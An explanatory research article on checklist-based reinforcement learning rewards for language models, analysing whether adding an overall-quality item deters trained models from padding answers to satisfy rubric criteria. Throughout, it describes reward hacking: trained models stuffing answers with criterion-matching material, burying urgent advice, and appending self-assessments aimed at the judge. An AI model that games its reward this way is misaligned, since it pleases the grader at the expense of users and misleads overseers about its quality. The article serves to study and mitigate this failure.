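# Does an overall-quality item stop models from padding answers to satisfy a checklist reward?

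## Checklist rewards, padded answers and the overall-quality item

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by running a test suite on code or checking a mathematics solution against an answer key. Medical advice, long explanations and most everyday questions have no answer key, so researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should do. A second language model checks the answer against each item. Models trained on such lists tend to produce long answers that satisfy many items but read badly. One proposed remedy is to include a judgment of the whole answer in the reward, most simply as another item on the list.

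### How a checklist becomes a reward

Rubrics come from education, where they list what a teacher should look for in a pupil's work. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric use with language models, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives a single overall judgment, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one uses small yes-or-no propositions. The checklists discussed here are atomic, and each prompt usually has its own.

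Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out what has become the standard recipe. They had a strong language model read a reference answer to each prompt and write 7 to 20 criteria from it, each with a label: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels then became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (A pitfall criterion has a positive wording, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer gains by meeting it.)

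*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how checklist training affects medical answers, includes a longer rubric with 32 criteria. It grades responses to someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric gives weight 10 to listing concrete warning signs, 9 to not stating a single certain diagnosis, 8 to saying explicitly that the pain follows a car accident, and 7 to describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries.

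During training the model under training, or *policy*, writes an answer. The *judge*, another language model, reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The reward is the normalized weighted sum of those verdicts:

$$R_{\text{sum}}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $m$ the number of criteria and $w_i$ the weight of criterion $i$; $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $i$ as met and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose checklists differ in length or weight. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation, though "summed reward" is plainer. In the car-accident rubric the weights total 233, so the warning signs are worth 10/233, or 4.3% of the maximum, and restating that there was an accident is worth 3.4%.

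Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should not do. The reward is still a sum, but the formula varies a little between papers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts for each offence, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead add reward for each offence the policy avoids.

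The number then has to change the model. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the judge scores them all. Each answer then receives an "advantage", in the form that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives:

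$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the size of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods estimate how good an answer ought to be with a separate critic model, typically as large as the policy itself; GRPO, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, takes that baseline from the group's own scores. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, though the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leave it out.

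Suppose four answers earn 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. A very small lead can therefore earn as large an advantage as a big one, and that advantage applies to the entire answer, including the text around the sentence that raised the score. If all the answers tie, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

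### When the criteria are met and the answer is worse

Criterion-stuffing, or padding, means adding material because it satisfies criteria, at the cost of focus and readability. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from information retrieval to explain why the reward allows this. The summed reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that appears in the answer, but not precision, the share of the answer that belongs there. The paper computes precision by splitting an answer into units of about a sentence and calculating the fraction that are both necessary and factually correct.

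An invented example shows how far reward and precision can diverge. Suppose an answer has ten correct sentences, nine of them necessary, and meets six of eight equally weighted criteria. Its reward is 0.75 and its precision is 0.9. If the model adds twenty sentences, two that meet the remaining criteria and eighteen that are unnecessary, the reward rises to 1.0 and precision falls to 11/30, or about 0.37. Precision can still understate the padding, because Ryu and colleagues judge a sentence necessary by whether it helps to meet the rubric. A sentence that meets a pointless criterion therefore counts as necessary, even though the person asking may have no use for it.

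Padding is easy to confuse with judge error. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger models unanimously did not. The errors fell into three roughly equal groups. The judge accepted part of a compound requirement (A without B), inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a match on topic when the criterion required a particular claim. In all three groups, the policy is rewarded for a criterion it didn't meet, so a better judge would help.

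Criterion-stuffed answers really do meet the criteria, so even a flawless judge would give them the same reward. Mahmoud and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Hacking the Rubric, Not the Verifier", where "verifier" means the judge. They use two comparisons to distinguish judge errors from rubric defects. To find judge errors, they regrade the same answers against the same rubric with stronger models. To find rubric defects, they ask strong judges which of two answers is better, once with the rubric and once without it. If the judges favour one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric is defective.

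Both failures are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to stand for, and not every study separates them. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists them side by side. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the judge and the rubric. This measure combines the two failures, so it reveals little about padding in particular. The distinction also depends on the criterion's wording. One word is enough if the criterion asks an answer to "mention" whiplash, but if it asks for a description, a lenient judge who accepts one word has made an error.

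### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3 models, small open-weight models from Alibaba, on the summed reward from medical checklists. It then tested them on prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria by physicians. In one example of padding, a trained model answers the five-word prompt "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words.

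Two physician-written criteria apply to this case. One requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency but without alarmism, and the emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to ask for missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or to give conditional advice that covers the likely situations. The test's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked both criteria unmet. A policy trained on a regrouped version of its checklists answered the same message in 5,277 characters, and the judge marked both met.

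These verdicts came from a language model, not a clinician. On a large set of physician-labelled examples, the same judge had an agreement score (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.62, against 0.65 for the average physician, so it is close to human graders on a task where they disagree a good deal. Only the first criterion concerns padding, and a short answer could fail the second too. The paper also does not report how the fever answer scored on a checklist of the kind used in training, so the example illustrates the failure but does not prove that the reward gave credit for it.

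Another answer in the same paper is closer to stuffing in the strict sense. The policy tells the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other material. The answer would satisfy a criterion that only requires the advice to appear, even though a person in an emergency might stop reading before reaching it.

A length cap alone does not catch such cases. The training runs already reduced the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the fever answer is only about 2,700 tokens long, at roughly four characters per token. The checklist score would not reveal the problem either, so the paper reports two scores. *Coverage* is the score on prompt-specific criteria of the kind the policy trained on. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria held out from training, which assess whether the answer serves this user and were written by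 physicians in the medical tests.

### Three ways to put the whole answer into the reward

The least intrusive change is to add an *overall item* to the sum, a single criterion worded the same for every prompt. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this item checks whether the response answers what was asked, stays in scope and suits the asker. Ryu and colleagues tested two such items, one on factual correctness and one requiring that "every part is needed, with nothing repeated, padded, tangential" or included only to sound thorough. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, averages a set of general criteria separately and gives them a weight of 0.3, against 0.7 for the prompt-specific criteria.

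An overall-quality item worth only as much as an ordinary criterion would have little effect among thirty others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets the item's weight by dividing the checklist's total weight by the number of groups, two to five, into which another arm of the study sorts the criteria. The car-accident rubric has four groups, so its overall item would weigh 58.25, as much as eight average criteria and a fifth of the enlarged total. A policy that fails the item loses that fifth but keeps its other points.

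In another design, the judge reads the answer together with the full checklist and its weights, then returns one number instead of separate scores to be summed. The number is usually from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, though "whole-checklist score" describes it better. The criteria still guide the judge, but no formula fixes how much each one adds to the score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) objects that such a score reveals less about any single criterion. In its admittedly informal model of a judge comparing two answers, the contributions of the other criteria dilute the effect of a difference on one criterion. This makes it harder to teach a particular criterion, but it may help if rewarding each criterion separately is what encourages padding.

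The remaining design keeps the sum and brings in a second score from elsewhere:

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{sum}}(x,y)+\lambda\,q(x,y)$$

The quality score $q$ comes either from a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers or from a rubric-free judge, a language model that scores or compares whole answers without seeing the checklist. The constant $\lambda$ sets the share of $q$ in the total reward.

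This is mathematically almost the same as adding the overall item. If the checklist's positive weights total $W$ and the overall item has weight $w_o$, the enlarged sum equals the mixture above with $\lambda = w_o/(W+w_o)$ and the item's verdict in place of $q$. However, the overall item gets a yes or no from the judge that grades the checklist, whereas $q$ is typically a graded score from a model that isn't given the checklist. A graded score can reward each cut to a padded answer, while a yes-or-no item gives no reward for trimming if the verdict is still no. The graded score also reflects any biases in the quality model.

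Method names in the literature don't always distinguish these designs. The method that *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) labels "GRPO-Rubrics" sounds like a summed reward but is a whole-checklist score. Gunjal and colleagues include a run on a fixed list of generic criteria, including conciseness, but that list replaces the prompt-specific checklist rather than adding to it. They also train on a rubric-free score from 1 to 10, but only by itself. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge is prompted to score each criterion and, in the same reply, to give separate marks for relevance, coherence and concision. This is close to a mixture, except that one judge does both jobs with the rubric in view. Results from any of these designs are at best indirect evidence about the overall-quality item.

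Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is far easier than listing all the ways it can become bloated, tangential or misleading. This is a reason to add an overall-quality item, which penalizes those unlisted failures without changes to the rest of the checklist or the training algorithm. If the item has enough weight, adding a paragraph that satisfies a minor criterion but fails the overall item lowers the total reward.

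The objection to an overall-quality item is that a language model judges it too. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of such judges, and Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because reward models trained on preferences overfit to length and formatting. An overall-quality item may reintroduce the same weakness, and the policy would then learn to write answers that look focused to the judge but are no better for the reader.

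## What the reward arithmetic predicts

Simple algebra shows how much weight an overall-quality item needs, and how reliable its judge must be, before a focused answer gets a higher reward than a padded one. It also shows why the item may stop working partway through training.

### One rate for every criterion

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$. If all the weights are positive and add up to $W$, the expected summed reward is

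$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{w_i}{W}\,p_i$$

Meeting criterion $i$ adds $w_i/W$ to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently someone needs care earns the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated if their weights are equal. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost nothing beyond what the model learned in its earlier training on text. A policy that maximizes expected reward should therefore meet the easy criteria first.

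*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) presents the fixed rate as the mathematical form of partial credit, which lets a policy improve on one criterion before it can manage the others. A right-or-wrong check, by contrast, allows only two reward levels.

The fixed rate also rewards guesswork, since the policy normally writes without seeing the checklist. Suppose a remark has a one-in-ten chance of matching one of 25 equally weighted criteria. On average it adds 0.1 × 1/25 = 0.004 to the reward, and a wrong guess doesn't lower the reward unless it triggers a penalty criterion. Twenty such remarks add 0.08 on average, although eighteen of them will typically match nothing.

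This argument is about which answers the reward favours. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that the argument does not prove the training algorithm will find the padded answers, but the paper tests the incentive directly by editing answers and recording how the reward changes.

### The break-even condition

Now add an overall item with weight $w_o$. Let $C$ be the total weight of the ordinary criteria that an answer meets and $p$ the chance that the judge passes it on the overall item. Its expected reward is

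$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{C+w_o\,p}{W+w_o}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of any comparison. A padded answer earns more than a focused one when

$$C_{\text{padded}}-C_{\text{focused}}\;>\;w_o\,(p_{\text{focused}}-p_{\text{padded}})$$

In words, padding still pays when the criterion weight it gains exceeds the item's weight times the fall in the item's chance of passing.

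Take a checklist of 25 criteria, each with weight 1. A focused answer meets 10 of them and a padded answer meets 16.

| Overall item | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.640 |
| Weight 6.25, only the focused answer passes | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| Weight 5, only the focused answer passes | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| Weight 6.25, the padded answer passes 40% of the time | 0.520 | 0.592 |

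Both weights follow the group-count rule in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which gives 6.25 for four groups of criteria and 5 for five. In this example, whether the better answer wins therefore depends on how the criteria were grouped, not on how bad the padding is.

Even at 6.25, the margin is small. The padded answer gains 6 and loses at most 6.25, so it scores higher on average if the judge passes it more than 4% of the time. It also scores higher if the judge always fails it but wrongly fails the focused answer more than 4% of the time.

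Real judges are much less consistent than that. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the training judge passed 46.0% of the untrained model's answers on the overall item. After the researchers added rubric terms to those answers, it passed 18.3%. The verdict does move in the right direction, but by 27.7 percentage points instead of the 100 in the second row of the table. With a weight of 6.25, that fall costs an answer 6.25 × 0.277, or about 1.7 criteria. Padding that gains one criterion would lose reward on average, and padding that gains two would still pay. To cancel a gain of six, the item would need a weight of almost 22, close to the other 25 criteria combined. (These pass rates are averages over many prompts and one kind of edit, so the result is a rough guide to scale.)

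The condition also applies to each addition separately. With a weight of 6.25 on the overall item, meeting one more criterion raises the expected reward unless the addition lowers the chance of passing the overall item by more than 16 percentage points. For the speculative remark above, which has a one-in-ten chance of a match, the threshold is only 1.6 percentage points. An overall item should discourage guesswork more easily than padding that reliably meets criteria.

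But an answer can lose the item's weight only once. When it is already certain to fail the item, more padding can't lower its chance of passing, and each extra criterion it meets adds its full weight to the score. In the example, a padded answer that meets 17 criteria scores 0.544, which beats the focused answer even with a perfect judge. One that meets all 25 scores 0.800. Staying focused and padding without restraint therefore both score higher than padding a little and failing the item.

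So far we have assumed a perfect judge for the ordinary criteria. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when the judge is imperfect on every criterion. They define a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times this gain. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge and yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71 and varied a lot between criteria.

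If the judge were equally unreliable on every criterion, the break-even point would not change, because both sides of the inequality would shrink by the same factor. The overall item may fail to deter padding if its gain is lower than that of the other criteria. Its gain seems likely to be lower, since "mentions whiplash" is easier to check than "stays in scope", and Fan and colleagues name ambiguous criteria as one source of the imbalance.

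Giving the overall-quality item more weight is an obvious correction, but it magnifies the judge's errors if the item is unreliable. Fan and colleagues tried something similar, using the true labels to rescale the scores until every criterion had the same gain. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* notes that independent judging errors average out across many equally weighted criteria, but this helps little when one verdict accounts for nearly half the total.

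### What GRPO does with the item

GRPO compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt, so the overall-quality item matters only when its verdict differs within the group. Suppose four answers meet 10, 12, 14 and 16 criteria and all fail the overall item. The item raises the denominator from 25 to 31.25, so each reward is 80% of what it would have been without it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that shared factor, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as without the item. *Rubric Dropout* removes random criteria during training and relies on the same cancellation of any normalizing factor shared by the whole group.

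If every answer passes, the item adds the same amount to each reward, and that amount also cancels. In both cases the policy still learns from the other criteria, so the incentive to pad remains and the item does nothing to counter it. If the total rewards are all equal, however, the formula would divide by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set all the advantages to zero in that case.

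If each answer independently had an 18.3% chance of passing, all eight in a group would fail about 20% of the time. At a 5% chance, all eight would fail 66% of the time. The true rates are probably higher because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. An overall item should therefore work best early in training, while some of the sampled answers are still focused. Once the policy pads nearly everything, a larger weight does not help, because most groups have no passing answer to reward.

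*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that with ordinary checklists, complete ties almost always occur because every answer meets the criteria, and almost never because every answer fails them. An overall item can instead produce ties because every answer fails it, since padding makes it harder to pass as training goes on. A graded score is one way to avoid this. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes two relevant design rules for GRPO. Rewards should vary whenever answers differ in quality, and they should not reduce partial credit to a binary result. The second rule applies directly to a yes-or-no item. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that over-optimization comes mainly from rewards that fail to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. A yes-or-no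 item has only one threshold, which may be well below the level where the best answers differ.

GRPO can still reinforce a padded answer when the focused answer earns a higher reward. If only the 10-criterion answer passes the item in the four-answer example, the rewards, including the item's weight, are 16.25, 12, 14 and 16 points. The corresponding advantages are +0.98, −1.49, −0.33 and +0.84. GRPO therefore reinforces the most heavily padded answer almost as strongly as the focused one, and only the two moderately padded answers get negative advantages. The item would need a weight above 12 for the 16-criterion answer to get a negative advantage in this group.

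These results assume that the judge is at least somewhat more likely to pass the focused answer. If it passes padded answers more often, the right-hand side of the break-even condition is negative. Suppose it passes focused answers 50% of the time and padded ones 70%. With a weight of 6.25, the padded answer gains an average of 1.25 from the item on top of its six extra criteria. Padding then earns reward even when the added text meets no criterion, and a heavier item makes that worse. Whether judges behave this way when a policy trains against them is an empirical question, but if they do, no choice of weight can correct for it.

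### Adding an item or imposing a gate

A gate is stricter than an added item, because failing it cancels the answer's other points as well. In its simplest form the reward is

$$R_{\text{gate}}(x,y)=g(x,y)\,R_{\text{sum}}(x,y)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the answer passes the overall judgment and 0 if it fails. If the gate verdict and the criterion verdicts err independently, padding pays only when

$$C_{\text{padded}}\;p_{\text{padded}}\;>\;C_{\text{focused}}\;p_{\text{focused}}$$

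With the gate, the ratio of the pass rates matters instead of the difference between them. In the worked example, the judge passes the padded answer 40% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.64 × 0.4, or 0.256, against 0.400 for the focused answer. The padded answer had scored higher with the added item. At the lower pass rates of 46.0% for the focused answer and 18.3% for the padded one, the focused answer still scores higher with the gate, 0.184 to 0.117, but the padded answer scores higher with an added item of weight 6.25, 0.549 to 0.412.

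The drawback of this robustness is that a focused answer the judge wrongly fails loses all its credit, even for criteria it met. If all the sampled answers to a prompt fail, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, including how to cover it better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a failure cancels the credit only within one group of criteria, and the group scores are added together. Padding can't offset a failure within the same group, but it can make up for the lost credit in another.

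### Attributes left out of the objective

The idea that optimizing an incomplete objective damages whatever it omits predates checklist rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of it. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine optimizes a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. All the attributes draw on a common resource, so once it is fully used, more of one means less of another.

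Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, as the paper notes, because the person may gain more than they lose. By the second theorem, they must eventually lose without limit when the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the outcomes that are both achievable and acceptable form a bounded set, so that a large enough move in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs usually produce such a set. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content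 diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

In the checklist setting, the proxy attributes are the criteria, and the omitted attributes include directness, focus and suitability for the person asking. The assumption of a common resource holds fairly well for focus, because a reader has limited attention and each extra paragraph uses some of it. It holds less well for other qualities. Correcting a wrong dose can improve both accuracy and coverage, and an untrained policy is usually far from the point where any gain in one quality requires a loss in another.

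The theory also assumes that the proxy always increases with its attributes, but a checklist has a maximum score. Once an answer meets all 25 criteria, the proof's swap of focus for coverage earns no more reward, and the pressure on focus stops. Training also ends after a few hundred steps, well short of the complete optimization in the theorems. The theory therefore supports the prediction that focus falls as coverage rises, but it doesn't imply that focus must fall to its minimum.

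An overall item may help by putting a missing attribute, focus, back into the proxy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) similarly models the true reward as a function of hidden criteria and argues that a good rubric should elicit all of them. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine's objective measures its attributes correctly, and a judge model supplies only an impression of focus. Where that impression differs from the answer's actual focus, the objective still omits actual focus. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework, finds conditions under which optimizing a proxy can end in catastrophe even when the proxy includes all the attributes that people care about.

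Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, including revising the proxy at intervals, each time choosing the attributes for which a small reallocation of the resource would benefit the person most. They prove that this guarantees improvement, provided the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. For checklist training, this suggests that the overall-quality item should not have a fixed weight. Coverage should earn most of the reward early on, when answers are short and miss important content, and focus should count for more as the answers grow. This schedule conflicts somewhat with GRPO, because raising the item's weight late has no effect if every sampled answer already fails it.

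### Piece rates and bonuses

Employers have faced a version of this problem for much longer. In 1992 Sears stopped paying its car mechanics commissions based on the profit from repairs that customers authorized, because mechanics had been misleading customers into unnecessary repairs. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) uses the case to introduce a model in which a firm combines a measurable target with a supervisor's judgment.

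A worker chooses an effort $a$, which is also the probability of producing something of value. The objective measure records a success with probability $\mu a$. The factor $\mu$ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and only the worker knows it in advance. On a high-$\mu$ day the target is easy to hit without doing much good, much like a prompt whose criteria are easy to satisfy. The firm pays a bonus $\beta$ for hitting the target and a bonus $b$ if the supervisor sees that the worker produced something of value. If effort costs the worker $\gamma a^2$, the worker chooses

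$$a=\frac{b+\mu\beta}{2\gamma}$$

so effort is too high on easy days and too low on hard ones. The best response is to pay less for the target the more it distorts effort:

$$\beta=\frac{1-b}{1+\operatorname{var}(\mu)}$$

With a variance of 1 and no subjective bonus $b$, the checklist weight $\beta$ should be 0.5. If $b$ is 0.6, $\beta$ should be 0.2. The checklist should count for less when the overall judgment is better.

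The supervisor in this version judges perfectly, but the firm often cannot base pay on that judgment alone, because no court can enforce a bonus that depends on someone's opinion. Workers believe the promise of a bonus only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by paying, which limits how large $b$ can be. A reward function doesn't have this problem, because the training code applies whatever score the judge gives. With a perfect judge there would be no reason to keep the checklist, so the reason for mixing the two must be that the overall judgment is unreliable.

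Baker and colleagues extend the model to that case. The supervisor's measure now has a distortion of its own, $\varepsilon$, and the worker may exploit it by doing whatever looks good to the supervisor regardless of its value. As the variance of $\varepsilon$ rises, the firm should rely less on the supervisor and more on the target. If the firm can always commit to paying, as a reward function can, a short calculation from their assumptions gives the ratio of the best bonuses:

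$$\frac{b}{\beta}=\frac{\operatorname{var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Each measure's weight should be inversely proportional to the variance of its distortion. Giving the overall item a fifth of the total weight would be right if the distortion in the judge's overall verdicts had four times the variance of the distortion in the checklist. Nobody who sets the weight by the number of groups has checked whether it does.

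The analogy has limits. The worker here chooses only how hard to try, whereas a policy also chooses what to put in the answer, and padding is a choice of that second kind. The ratio also depends on an assumption that fits a judge model badly, namely that the two distortions are independent. If one judge grades both the criteria and the item, and is lenient towards long answers in both roles, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ rise together. Writing $c$ for their covariance, the same calculation gives

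$$\frac{b}{\beta}=\frac{\operatorname{var}(\mu)-c}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)-c}$$

When the overall judgment is more distorted than the checklist score, the item's best weight shrinks as $c$ grows and reaches zero when $c$ equals the variance of $\mu$. At that point the overall judgment contains the checklist score's errors plus more of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest combining several evaluators whose biases are independent, as universities do with tenure committees. For a reward function, that is a reason to take the overall judgment from a different model than the one that grades the checklist, though two models that both prefer long answers would not have independent biases.

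## What judges say of models trained on checklists alone

The arithmetic implies that a policy trained only on a summed reward will write longer, more complete and less focused answers. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this prediction. They took their method for finding rubric defects, which compares strong judges' preferences with and without the checklist, and applied it to a model's answers from before and after training.

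### One set of answers, two verdicts

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the generation before Alibaba's Qwen3, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. They trained separately on each subject, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The checklists came from RubricHub, a dataset of criteria written by language models, with about 26 per prompt. A panel of three models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then among the best available) evaluated the results. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

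The strong-judge medical run is the most informative about padding, because judging errors account for less of its reward. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of test prompts when it could see the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it couldn't. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. The trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 of those, while the opposite happened on only 8.

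The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. Conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, while completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63.

Ryu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same starting model, dataset and rubric-free judge prompt. But they used a different training judge, three passes through the data instead of five, and GPT-5.4 as the only final judge. Their trained model won 3.1% of its medical comparisons with the untrained one. The table shows how each rating changed during medical training in the original strong-judge run and the repeat.

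| | Original run, RubricHub prompts | Original run, HealthBench prompts | Repeat, RubricHub prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 to 5,778 | 2,067 to 3,444 | 2,432 to 9,195 |

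In the repeat, the average answer was probably close to the 2,000-token limit. One sample answer, to a question about allergies and coughing, signs off as "Qwen" three times and continues each time. It recommends the same three antihistamines in four places. Repeating advice can't earn credit for the same criterion twice, but the later parts also add inhalers, the drug montelukast and HEPA air filters, and each new item is another chance to match a criterion.

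The effect was smaller in science. The trained model won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons in the original strong-judge run and 38.6% in the repeat.

The effect was also smaller when the original medical model answered HealthBench prompts. The reversal occurred on 33% of the prompts with two clear winners, compared with 70% on RubricHub. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give more weight to avoiding faults. That could explain why judges who saw the checklist favoured the trained model less strongly, but not why the answers grew less or why their rubric-free ratings fell less, because the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the rubric-free judges never saw them. Differences between the prompts seem a more likely reason.

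### How much comes from judge error

With the weak training judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge it fell by 0.95 and 0.31, less than half as much in each subject. (The medical figure differs slightly from the one in the table because the table averages the whole panel.) Answers also grew less with the strong judge, to 2.8 times their original length in medicine instead of 4.1 times. Padding that satisfies the criteria can explain at most the decline that remains with the strong judge. This comparison uses only one run per judge.

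*MetaRubric* measures judge error more directly, by having the training judges grade edited answers. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. In one, it removed everything that satisfied the target criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, it removed generic statements but kept the required content.

When the required content was removed, GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were removed, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The paper calls credit given without the required content "vacuous credit". In its leading example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a heart patient lives, because check-up schedules vary by region. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

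This is judge error rather than criterion-stuffing, because the rewarded content is absent, but the two can look similar. If cautious generalities earn credit for many specific criteria, training rewards the model for writing more of them, and its answers may become long and vague. When *MetaRubric* trained Qwen3-8B with these two judges, the training reward rose while a stronger panel's scores on the same kind of criteria fell. In the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, the panel's checklist scores kept rising, so the model did meet more criteria as its answers became less concise.

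Some added text seems to be meant only for the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts such additions on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. A policy trained with a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the untrained model. Of those 133 answers, 56 included a statement that the instructions had been followed. Ignoring the first line, the last line and any bold or italic markup recovered 12 percentage points of the policy's accuracy, so many of the failures were in the added material. Policies trained with other rewards in that study did not add such text as often.

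### What the checklists pay for

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the judge must check. *Presence-based* criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. *Absence-based* criteria reward it for being free of something, such as errors or invented details. Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

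The next table shows how often the medical model met each type before and after training. The last column is the weight times the change, which gives the type's contribution to the total score.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
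| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Correctness the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |

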